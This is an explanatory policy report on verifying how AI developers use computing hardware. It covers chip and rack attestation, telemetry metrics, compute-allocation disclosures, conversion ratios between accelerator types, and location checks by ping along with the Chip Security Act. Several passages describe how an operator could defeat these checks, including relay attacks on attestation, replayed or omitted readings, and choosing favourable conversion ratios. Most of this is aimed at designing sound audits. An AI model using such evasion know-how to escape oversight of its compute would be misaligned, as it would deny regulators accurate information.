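Each chiplet in a package may run its own firmware, so a root of trust on one chiplet needs reliable reports on the state of the others. On 12 November 2026, the consortium behind UCIe, an open standard for connecting chiplets, released version 4.0, which includes a feature called Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State. The feature helps the system verify that each chiplet is operating as expected and protects against false reports. Version 4.0 also protects management messages between chiplets from alteration in both directions, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*, which carries the consortium's press release.

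Suppose an accelerator combines one company's compute chiplet with another company's input-output chiplet, which holds the root of trust. Without trusted reporting, altered firmware on the compute chiplet could report itself as the approved version, and the root of trust would sign that report. The new trusted reporting feature addresses this weakness, but it will take time to reach products because chip designers have only just received the specification text. The UCIe Consortium has broad backing, and ServerNews lists AMD, Intel, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC among its members. However, UCIe 2.0 made all management functions optional, including those for chiplet security. A monitoring standard should therefore require trusted reporting by name rather than accept a general claim of UCIe compliance.

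The same problem arises with a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. An auditor who checked each of the rack's processors separately would receive 108 reports, not counting the switches, and all of them could be valid even if the chips weren't in the same rack.

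An operator could hide altered chips with a relay attack. Software on the declared server would forward each challenge to an unaltered chip of the same model in another building and return that chip's signed report. The auditor would then receive a report with a genuine signature, the correct hash and a fresh challenge. One defence is for each chip to sign the keys it uses on its encrypted links, together with its measurements, so that the auditor can confirm that neighbouring chips' reports identify each other. Nertney and Gilson say the industry has yet to solve how to bind separate components into one trusted system, and they also cite inconsistent implementations and missing standards for attestation policy. They work for the company with the most developed rack-scale product, so the difficulty is probably real.

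### Where the makers still differ

Nvidia controls most of the checking of its own chips. It runs one service that publishes reference values and another that compares evidence with them, as Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains. The second service returns its verdict as a token signed by Nvidia. A customer can also check a GPU with a local tool, but Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service. Customers can run Trustee, an open-source verifier, themselves, but if they set it up according to Nvidia's instructions, it passes GPU evidence to Nvidia's service.

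This is convenient for a company that already trusts Nvidia, but in an audit between rival governments it gives the chipmaker's home country a great deal of influence over the result. Nvidia also collects the IP address behind each request and the GPU's unique identity, so an auditor that used the service to check a foreign site would be telling Nvidia which chips it was inspecting.

Chipmakers can leave verification to others. Ruiloba Portilla notes that Intel offers two systems for its host processors, one that relies on Intel's own service and one that lets organisations run their own verification. AMD has a separate system of keys for its processors, and Arm's TrustZone has no built-in attestation. An independent verifier would be especially important for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which run largely in data centres that their designers operate. If Google also ran the verifier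 for its TPUs, one company would design the chip, operate it and judge the evidence about it.

Publishing reference values is at least as important as running the service, since an auditor can't interpret a hash without something to compare it with. Nvidia sets a useful precedent by letting anyone query its collection. The IETF's wiki reproduces entries for particular versions of an H100 driver, a GPU's start-up firmware, a network card and a switch. Nvidia signs its entries in either SWID, an older way of labelling software, or CoRIM, a newer format from the IETF. A common standard could reasonably choose one.

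The auditor also needs a policy for deciding whether to accept firmware whose hash matches a known version. A chip might run genuine firmware that is a year old and has a known security flaw. One auditor might accept it with a deadline for updating, and another might reject it. Unless the standard states which versions are acceptable and for how long, a developer could pass in one country and fail in another with identical equipment.

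Chipmakers can also differ in what they measure. Caliptra signs the measurements it receives from the rest of the chip, so the chipmaker must make sure nothing important is missing. Suppose one maker counts operations in firmware on the accelerator and another counts them in the driver, which runs on the host. If both measure only the accelerator's firmware, a developer could falsify the second maker's counts without changing any hash. A monitoring standard should require each maker to measure whatever code produces the count, wherever it runs.

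Ruiloba Portilla's survey of 84 relevant standards from 19 organisations found no attestation protocol that worked across all the main types of protected computing. Only 14% of the standards applied specifically to GPUs, but that figure overstates the gap, because another 56% don't depend on the type of processor, and SPDM is useful for GPUs without mentioning them. The survey concludes that verification must stay limited to host processors until GPU standards mature, which seems too pessimistic because Nvidia already attests its GPUs. The percentages are rough, since this was a student project that used AI tools to find and rate the standards, with a person checking the results.

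### Three makers at one site

Suppose an auditor has to check a site with 8,000 accelerators from Nvidia, 3,000 from maker B and 1,000 from maker C. Assume that B and C have arrangements similar to Nvidia's but incompatible with them. One request to Nvidia's service can cover up to eight GPUs, so the Nvidia chips would need at least 1,000 requests.

For each maker, the auditor needs software that collects evidence from the chips, software that obtains and reads reference values, and a connection to the verification service. That is nine tools for three makers. The auditor also has to make three decisions about each maker:

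- whether it issues certificates only to genuine chips and withdraws them when a key leaks
- whether its reference values correspond to firmware that does what the maker claims
- whether its verification service gives honest verdicts

If all three makers adopt the same messages and formats, and the auditor runs one verifier for all of them, the auditor needs only three tools. It still has to decide whether to trust each maker's certificates and firmware, which makes six decisions, and whether to trust its own verifier, which makes seven. Host processors from two more companies would bring the total to five makers.

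| Arrangement | Tools | Trust decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three makers, separate formats and services | 9 | 9 |
| Three makers, common formats and one independent verifier | 3 | 7 |
| Five makers, separate formats and services | 15 | 15 |
| Five makers, common formats and one independent verifier | 3 | 11 |

Common formats therefore reduce the auditor's work much more than they reduce the trust it must place in others. Reducing the remaining trust decisions takes other measures. Chipmakers could publish the source code of the firmware that matters for monitoring, so that the auditor could build it and compare the hash of the result with the reference value. The auditor could also register each chip in person when the operator installs it. Caliptra lets an owner burn up to 32 bytes of new random data into the chip's fuses, which gives the chip a fresh key that a thief with only the old factory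 secret can't derive. The ConnectX-8 has spare slots for a customer's own certificates. Either feature could support a second certificate, issued by the auditor, although Caliptra leaves the issuing procedure to its users.

In-person registration would protect against a secret stolen at the factory or in transit. It wouldn't help if the operator extracted the secret afterwards, and it requires someone to supervise 12,000 installations.

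### What a valid attestation does not prove

A valid attestation shows that a chip with a certified key reported approved firmware when the auditor asked, but not what the chip computed. An H100 can train a large model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather on the same firmware, and its attestation would look the same in each case.

Measuring the job's software as well as the firmware helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a developer attests a training program that reads the size of the model and the length of the run from a settings file. If the measurement leaves out that file, the same valid attestation could accompany a run of 10^23 operations or one of 10^26. Measuring the file too would close this gap, but the auditor would still need a signed record of what happened after the program started.

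Another limit is that many systems measure software only when it starts, while a training run can last for months. An attacker who found a flaw in the approved firmware could take control of it in memory on the second day without changing the stored file. A fresh challenge would still produce a valid report, since the chip would sign the measurements it took at start-up. Ruiloba Portilla found just one standard on protecting software while it runs, and it had little relevance to AI verification. Restarting the chips more often would limit how long such an attack could last, but some computing time would be lost.

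Attestation also covers only chips that respond, so it can't reveal undeclared ones. A certificate doesn't contain the chip's current location, but a location check can use the attested identity to confirm which chip is responding.

Researchers have published physical attacks that defeated some confidential-computing products. A standard therefore has to state which attacks a chip must resist, and a security evaluation has to test whether it does. In its Caliptra documents, CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open up the chip. It strongly recommends defences against tampering with the power supply or reading secrets from power use, but leaves the physical countermeasures to the chipmaker. The operator of an audited data centre could attempt all of these attacks.

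The standard also has to specify what happens after a key leaks. Caliptra's factory identity can't be renewed, and its certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chipmaker run an online service showing which certificates it has withdrawn, and a monitoring standard should require this.

Giving each chip its own key limits the damage from an extracted key, provided the auditor rejects any identity that appears twice. Suppose a developer wanted to run altered firmware on 4,000 accelerators and sign false reports for them, and a laboratory needed a day to extract one chip's key. Falsifying all the reports would take 4,000 laboratory-days, compared with one if the chips shared a key.

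## Recording compute use in a form that covers every chip

An auditor can use attestation to identify which chips are present and what firmware they run. Finding out how a developer used them also requires records kept over weeks or months. Accelerators already produce many readings, but two makers can use the same term for different measurements, and the readings pass through the owner's software before anyone else sees them.

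### What accelerators report now

An accelerator has sensors for power and temperature, and counters for memory errors, data sent over its links and time spent working. Each maker supplies software that collects these readings on the host processor. Nvidia's nvidia-smi shows the state of the GPUs in one server, and its DCGM package gives more detail across a data centre. AMD has amd-smi, Amazon has neuron-monitor for its own chips, and Google shows TPU readings in its cloud monitoring service.

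These tools report much the same information in different terms. When an Nvidia GPU has a fault, its driver logs a numbered "Xid" code, and code 79 means the host has lost contact with the GPU. An operator who also buys AMD accelerators has to learn another set of codes and write new alarms for them. Several shared interfaces are meant to reduce this work.

| Interface | Who maintains it | Where the readings come out | What it mainly carries |
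|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' own tools | Each chipmaker | Host processor | Power, utilisation, memory, errors and link traffic |
| Redfish | DMTF | The server's management controller | Power, temperature, faults and firmware versions |
| gNMI with YANG | OpenConfig and the IETF | Switches and other network equipment | A continuous stream of traffic and error counts |
| Accelerator management specifications | Open Compute Project | The connection between accelerator and management controller | Sensor readings, fault reports and firmware updates |
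| UALink Manageability 1.0 | UALink Consortium | UALink switches and accelerators | The state of the scale-up network |

With Redfish, management software requests a web address on the management controller and receives a structured list of names and values. With gNMI, the software subscribes once, and the device then sends readings at a set interval or whenever they change. YANG is a language for defining the names, types and units of those readings, so that two companies' switches can describe a port the same way. The Open Compute Project's specifications build on DMTF's message formats, so a cloud company can monitor a new accelerator without writing much new software.

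UALink sensibly adopted interfaces that operators already use. Besides Redfish and gNMI, its April 2026 management specification supports YANG and SAI, a common set of commands for controlling switch chips, according to ServerNews. The specification would let an operator see how much data passed between accelerators, but not what the accelerators calculated. Few native UALink switches are now likely to appear, so operators may have little equipment to use it on.

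All these interfaces standardise how a reading is transmitted, and often what it is called, but they do much less to standardise how the chip calculates it.

### One word, several measurements

Utilisation is the most misleading measure, because its name suggests how much of the chip is in use, which is what an auditor wants to know. In nvidia-smi, it is the share of a short sampling period, at most a second long, during which at least one piece of code was running on the GPU. A small calculation on one of the H100's 132 processing cores therefore counts the same as a large one that uses them all.

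Google reports two figures for a TPU. The duty cycle is the share of the last 60 seconds in which the chip was processing something, similar to Nvidia's utilisation figure. TensorCore utilisation is the number of operations the chip's main calculating units performed, as a percentage of the most they could have performed. A job that keeps a chip constantly busy at 40% of its peak speed would score 100% on the duty cycle and 40% on TensorCore utilisation.

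This can lead to a large overestimate. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s ran for 60 days at 40% of their peak and performed 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If an auditor took a utilisation reading of 100% from nvidia-smi and multiplied it by the chips' peak speed and running time, they would calculate 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer would appear to have used two and a half times as much computing as it did, even though it reported its readings honestly.

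Other readings can also mislead. Memory utilisation in nvidia-smi is the share of time in which the memory was being read or written, though many engineers would take it to mean how full the memory is. Power is less ambiguous but not always accurate. In 2023 Zeyu Yang, Karel Adamek and Wesley Armour found that nvidia-smi's power readings for the A100 and H100 covered only a quarter of the running time. A job whose power use rises and falls quickly could therefore look more or less demanding than it is.

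Redfish doesn't solve this problem, because it has a percentage field for how busy a processor is but lets each maker choose how to measure it. Nvidia could base the percentage on time occupied and Google on operations performed, and both products would pass a conformance test.

A monitoring standard should require raw counts of operations completed in each number format, bytes read from memory, bytes sent over the links and seconds the chip was occupied. Anyone can calculate percentages from these counts, but not the reverse. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is broadly right that compute can be quantified through operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, but these are separate quantities, and a chip can be strong in one and weak in another.

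### Why the owner's readings are weak evidence

A sensor or counter on the chip produces a reading. The chip's firmware passes it to the driver on the host, the chipmaker's tool reads it from the driver, and a collecting program stores it in a database, from which the auditor receives an extract. The owner controls every step after the firmware and can change the reading at any of them without altering the code that attestation measures.

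Redfish bypasses the host processor, which helps if the host is faulty or an outside attacker controls it. Bypassing the host gives little protection against the owner, whose staff administer the management controller too. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also collects its readings through software on the customer's machines.

The owner could understate compute use without inventing numbers. It could leave some servers out of the program that collects readings, or save two weeks of readings from a period of low use and submit them again later.

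The chip could close some of these gaps by signing each reading with a key that its attestation covers. If each signed reading included the time and a running serial number, an auditor could detect an old or missing reading. Signing wouldn't reveal servers left out of the records, so the auditor also needs a list of chips and a power meter. Unsigned readings still have some value, because falsified readings for a large job have to be consistent across power, memory and network traffic. Software can generate consistent readings, though, so this mostly deters careless cheating.

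*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes that the two sides don't trust each other's electronics at all. The design combines the network taps and reruns described earlier, and produces a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand. Neither side has to trust any single component, except analogue parts that both can inspect, because repeated calculations and physical monitoring check the results. The resulting evidence is much stronger than a utilisation log, but producing it takes much more equipment.

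### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed starting with records companies can already produce. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for developers to report regularly how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, and for outside auditors to verify the reports. Like Baker and colleagues, Lifland separates checking declared computing from ruling out hidden computing.

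The group wants these disclosures mainly to slow AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project proposal from August, included the option of requiring companies to use all their computing to run finished models. Either that rule or a cap on research would require someone to measure how a company divides its computing. Lifland argues that safeguard rules need this measurement too, since a company could switch off a required safeguard on hidden chips.

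Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure. The company first logs every job in a database, measured in chip-hours (one chip assigned to a job for one hour). A row in their invented example records a research job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200, with the name of its owner, the training script and the dataset. What else the log contains depends on the job:

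| Type of job | What the log adds to chip type and time |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that started it or that it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, the conversation if the company keeps it, and whether the company trains on it |
| Running models internally | Account, model, tokens, conversation if kept, whether the company trains on it, and links to research jobs it launched |
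| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, conversation if kept, and a link to the job being monitored |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many of them. Without them, an agent logged as internal model use could launch a hundred training experiments that nobody connected to it. Some customers also have contracts under which the company keeps no copy of their conversations, so the auditor can't read them to check whether the "customer" was really the company's own research team.

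Next, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and classifies each job using both AI and human judgement. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, including work that also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't do much capabilities work under another label.

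The company then estimates how much of its computing is idle, including spare machines, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. In the proposal's invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the total, other research 4%, serving customers 19%, checks for misuse 4% and idle time 7%. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the company also trains on, which brings the capabilities share to 66%.

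The company would publish these figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios and estimated error. It would also describe around 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of that category's computing were really capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. The sample would not detect research disguised as customer service, because customer service is a different category.

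Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers start by including it in the safety framework they must publish under California's SB 53, then move it to financial reports or regulation with real penalties as soon as possible. They expect liability to make chief executives check their own companies more carefully. This seems plausible, since some false figures would come from staff acting without their managers' knowledge.

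### What the 6% error means

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have a powerful reason to cheat. They identify seven attacks, five of them at the logging stage. The other two are running research on compute missing from the company's records and misclassifying capabilities work, and they worry that both could happen without anyone deliberately lying.

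They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under this pressure, but this estimate doesn't come from a trial audit. For it to hold, the extra measures would have to catch nearly everything that the seven attacks could hide, including computing that appears in no log. The figure is a reasonable design target but a poor basis for a legal limit until somebody has tested it on a real company. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog the next day, they said they had published quickly and were "not very confident" in any given detail.

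The consequences also depend on what the 6% is a percentage of, so a standard would have to specify this. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% on capabilities research, which they estimate would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. If the error is six percentage points of the company's total computing, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%.

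### Choosing a unit

Chip-hours from different chips can't be added directly, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Companies don't always use this unit. OpenAI has reported its computing in terms of electrical power, with 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear whether that figure includes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products.

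Power draw is a poor measure of computing capacity because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million H100s. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws roughly 132 kilowatts, and each of its chips has about 2.5 times the H100's peak arithmetic speed. If OpenAI had only those racks, the same power would run the equivalent of about 2.6 million H100s.

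The H100-equivalent is based on peak arithmetic speed, which matters most in large training runs. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating, so memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) can matter more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes Nvidia's H200 as "essentially a memory-heavy version" of the H100. An H200 equals one H100 by peak arithmetic speed but 1.43 by memory bandwidth, because it reads 4.8 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35.

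Unusual designs are even harder to compare. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that Groq, Cerebras and others build fast memory into the processor itself, so a comparison based on external memory doesn't work for their chips. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops and 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. That chip would count as roughly 60 to 130 H100s by arithmetic, depending on the number format, and as about 6,300 by memory bandwidth. The same article argues that some chips do more useful work per operation than a GPU, so even the arithmetic figures aren't directly comparable.

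Totals also don't show how the chips are arranged. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 300,000 of the newest chips, tightly connected in a few data centres that can train very large models. The other has perhaps 50,000 of the newest chips and makes up the rest with a huge number of weaker ones. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. It is meant for running models, so an auditor who also used it for training would again be applying a measure to the wrong kind of work.

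### A fleet of three chips

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A company has 40,000 H100s, 20,000 TPU v7s (Google's seventh-generation chips) and 100,000 Trainium2s, all busy for two weeks. Research uses every H100 and TPU, and customers use every Trainium2. The ratios below come from the makers' published specifications, with Amazon's totals for a 16-chip Trainium2 server divided by 16.

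| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 7.37 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Trainium2 | 1,300 | 2.88 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

By peak arithmetic, the TPUs count as 46,600 H100s and the Trainium2s as 66,000. With the 40,000 real H100s, the fleet comes to 152,600 H100 equivalents. Research's share is 86,600, or 57%. By memory bandwidth, the TPUs count as 44,000 H100s and the Trainium2s as 86,000, so the fleet comes to 170,000 H100 equivalents and research's share is 49%.

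A third method is to run the same job on each chip and time it. The result depends on the model, software and batch size, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a TPU v7 does the work of 1.8 H100s in a training test and 2.4 in a test of answering customer queries, while a Trainium2 does the work of 0.5 H100s in training and 0.8 in answering queries.

| Method of conversion | TPU v7 | Trainium2 | Fleet total | Research share |
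|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip counts as one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160,000 | 38% |
| Peak arithmetic | 2.33 | 0.66 | 152,600 | 57% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.20 | 0.86 | 170,000 | 49% |
| Training test | 1.8 | 0.5 | 126,000 | 60% |
| Customer-service test | 2.4 | 0.8 | 168,000 | 52% |
| Each chip tested on the job it does | 1.8 | 0.8 | 156,000 | 49% |

The company's behaviour is the same in every row. The two methods based only on published specifications differ by about seven points, which is more than the 6% error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve for the whole audit, on either reading of that figure.

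The shares change from row to row only because research and customers use different mixes of chips. If research took 40% of the hours on each type, its share would be 40% in every row. Some chips suit training and others suit serving, so companies have good reasons not to divide them this way, and the ratio will probably affect the shares in most real fleets.

Which method gives the lower figure for research depends on which chips the company uses for it. If the company moved its research to the Trainium2s and its customers to the other chips, research would be 43% by arithmetic and 51% by bandwidth, so arithmetic would now give the lower figure. Under a 15% cap, the company could use about 34,700 Trainium2s for research if the cap were measured by arithmetic and about 29,700 if it were measured by bandwidth. If it used TPUs for research instead, it could use about 9,800 by arithmetic and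 about 11,600 by bandwidth.

### Keeping companies from picking the ratio

Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its conversion ratios, which lets readers notice an odd choice. But publishing them doesn't make two companies' figures comparable if one bases its ratios on arithmetic and the other on bandwidth. A standard should therefore set one table of ratios for all companies, maintained by somebody other than the companies.

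The table has to start by defining a chip. A GB200 contains two GPU packages, each with two pieces of processing silicon, so one GB200 running for an hour could be logged as one, two or four chip-hours. In 2025 Nvidia planned to name its next rack NVL144, counting pieces of silicon, but it later went back to counting packages and called the rack NVL72.

Peak arithmetic also needs a precise definition. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure used above, because it assumes that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. Newer Nvidia chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and this doubles their advertised speed again. A company could lower its reported research share by using the largest advertised figure for the chips serving its customers and the figure without these increases for its research chips, and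 both would come from the makers' own documents.

Measured throughput is closest to what the chips really do, but it is the easiest method to manipulate if the company runs the tests. In the last row of the table, each chip is tested on its own job. If the company left the training software badly tuned, a TPU might do the work of only 1.2 H100s in the test, and the research share would fall from 49% to 44%. An independent laboratory would have to run the tests with software that the chipmaker had a chance to tune, and repeat them when the software improved. The standard should also specify when new ratios take effect and require companies to recalculate earlier disclosures, because otherwise a change in the ratios could look like a change in research.

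Idle chips create a different loophole. If a cap limits research to a share of all computing capacity, new racks that nobody has switched on raise the total and therefore the research allowance. Adding 30,000 idle H100s to the fleet above would let the company use another 4,500 H100-equivalents for research under a 15% cap. Counting only chips in use would remove that incentive, but it would give the company a reason to run pointless jobs on spare machines and report them as customer service. Excluding new racks until they first do real work, and checking claims that chips are idle against power meter readings, would largely solve both problems.

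Even with a fixed table, a company can do its research on whichever chip the table undervalues. One defence is to calculate the share by both arithmetic and bandwidth and apply the cap to the higher result. The invented company would then report 57% with its original arrangement and 51% after moving its research to the Trainium2s. Some honest companies would have to report a higher share than a fairer measure would give, but the rule is simple and needs no laboratory.

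The company could also give the auditor the chip-hours before any conversion. For the two weeks in the example, these are 13.4 million H100-hours and 6.7 million TPU-hours for research, and 33.6 million Trainium2-hours for customers. Anyone with these numbers can apply a different conversion ratio and check whether the conclusion still holds, though the numbers would also interest the company's rivals.

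Chips that a developer designs for itself are harder to rate. Outsiders can rent a TPU or a Trainium2 and time it, but if a company never sells or rents out its accelerator, the only published specifications may be its own. A standard would need to give such a chip no ratio until an independent laboratory has measured one, and to set a deliberately high default for research in the meantime.

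## Checking where chips are

A company's disclosure of how it divides its computing can cover only the chips it lists, so an auditor also needs to check that those chips are where the company claims. Location verification, which does this, is also the monitoring function closest to becoming a legal duty for several chipmakers at once, mainly because of smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but some reach China anyway. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual route. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000.

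Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled vary widely. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number at tens of thousands a year. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure probably understates the total because court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors discovered.

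### Distance from delay

The most discussed method is a ping check. It uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place near where the chip should be. The landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns, as in attestation. The landmark measures the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km:

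maximum distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

If a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore landmark in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km of the landmark. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The reply rules out all of mainland China, as well as Ho Chi Minh City (1,100 km) and Jakarta (900 km), but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, or in much of central Sumatra.

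A careful checker would allow a slightly greater distance, because radio signals and light in hollow-core fibre, a newer type with an air channel in the middle, travel at nearly 300 km a millisecond. This raises the limit for a 5-millisecond reply to 750 km, which still excludes China.

A second landmark narrows the area. If the same chip answered a server in Kuala Lumpur in 2.5 milliseconds, it would be within 250 km of that city, and so not in Singapore. Distinguishing places on either side of a border is harder. A chip that replied to the Singapore server in 1 millisecond could still be in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, or on the Indonesian island of Batam. That imprecision matters little to an official worried about China, but a treaty inspector checking a particular building would need a more precise method.

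An operator can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is much stronger evidence than a slow one. A chip in Singapore on a congested connection might reply in 30 milliseconds, and so might a chip in Shenzhen. The checker can try a hundred times and keep the fastest result, since one fast reply is enough. If every reply is slow, the chip's location is unconfirmed, but that doesn't prove the chip was smuggled.

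The time the chip takes to sign causes a similar problem. If signing takes 20 milliseconds and the signal takes 5, the total of 25 gives a limit of 2,500 km, which reaches southern China. The checker could subtract the 20, but an operator who got the signing time down to 10 could then place the chip 1,000 km beyond the calculated limit. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution for other devices, called distance bounding. The device commits to a secret value, uses it in a very quick exchange that the checker times, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. A standard for several chipmakers would have to adopt something like this or set a signing time that no chip can beat.

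Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay checks are harder to fake and precise enough for export enforcement. An internet address is weaker evidence than either. In October the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips through monitoring pages that anyone could open. Their addresses mapped to China, but Lava warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, with a proxy routing its traffic through China. A smuggler could also give a chip in Shenzhen a Singapore address, but the detour over fibre would add at least 26 milliseconds to its replies.

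### What a fast reply leaves open

A chip in Singapore can pass a location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Location rules don't address this. The AI Overwatch Act, which has advanced alongside the location bill, includes provisions against remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Eastland.

Chips also don't reply while they are in a crate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage, and Grunewald's account suggests that many chips go missing at that stage. An operator can also disconnect a working chip, so the rules for silent chips matter as much as the delay measurement. Suppose a scheme covers 100,000 chips and 2% of them are offline for repair at any time. A smuggler who has taken 500 can hide them among the 2,000. If most repairs take a week and an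 inspector visits whenever a chip has been silent for 30 days, the missing 500 soon stand out.

### Inspections, video and company statements

Unlike a ping check, an on-site count works for data centres with no outside connection and can find chips left switched off in a storeroom, but its value depends on surprise. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" inspections in the bill need not be random or at short notice, so an operator might have time to move chips in or out. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

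Remote video costs less than a visit, but IAPS warns that an operator could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. In a third arrangement, the company signs a statement that it still has all its chips. This can work for a cloud company that owns and runs its data centres, because it faces penalties if it lies, but it offers little protection against a shell company that plans to disappear.

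| Method | What it shows | Main way to defeat it | How often it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips present, including any switched off | Advance warning, borrowed chips | Perhaps once or twice a year |
| Remote video | What the operator shows the camera | Staging or synthetic footage | Monthly or on request |
| Company statement | What the company is willing to sign | Lying | As often as the rules require |
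| Ping check | A maximum distance for each connected chip | A copied key | Hourly or more |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the options in September 2026. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET found ping checks to be the cheapest. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports the same finding, but neither article gives the cost figures.

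Other estimates support CSET's ranking but disagree about the cost. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of setting up a system and running it for several years at under $1 million, which would pay for 100 such servers for less than five months. The lower figure makes sense only with far fewer servers or with existing ones, such as the ordinary Google cloud servers used in a demonstration on H100 chips.

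If we assume a site inspection costs $30,000, two visits a year to each of 500 sites would cost $30 million, more than twice the highest landmark estimate. The same schedule for five very large sites would cost $300,000, less than a network of 100 landmarks. IAPS suggests combining the methods by running ping checks all the time and inspecting a site when something looks wrong. This seems the best use of an export agency's small staff.

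### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version on 15 May. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. A draft circulated in the House that July extended the deadline to a year and added audits and company certifications as alternatives to ping checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

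Huizenga then offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to include it in the final package with minimal changes. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The final text had not appeared, so the best guide to the contents is the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

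Under that version, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, which includes any country under a US arms embargo. The text lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
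- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- ping checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

If the president signed the bill in mid-December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on the options by mid-July 2027, propose rules by mid-September and issue a final rule by mid-December. Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years and could require them up to two years after that, so they might not be required until late 2030.

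| Point | Position in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
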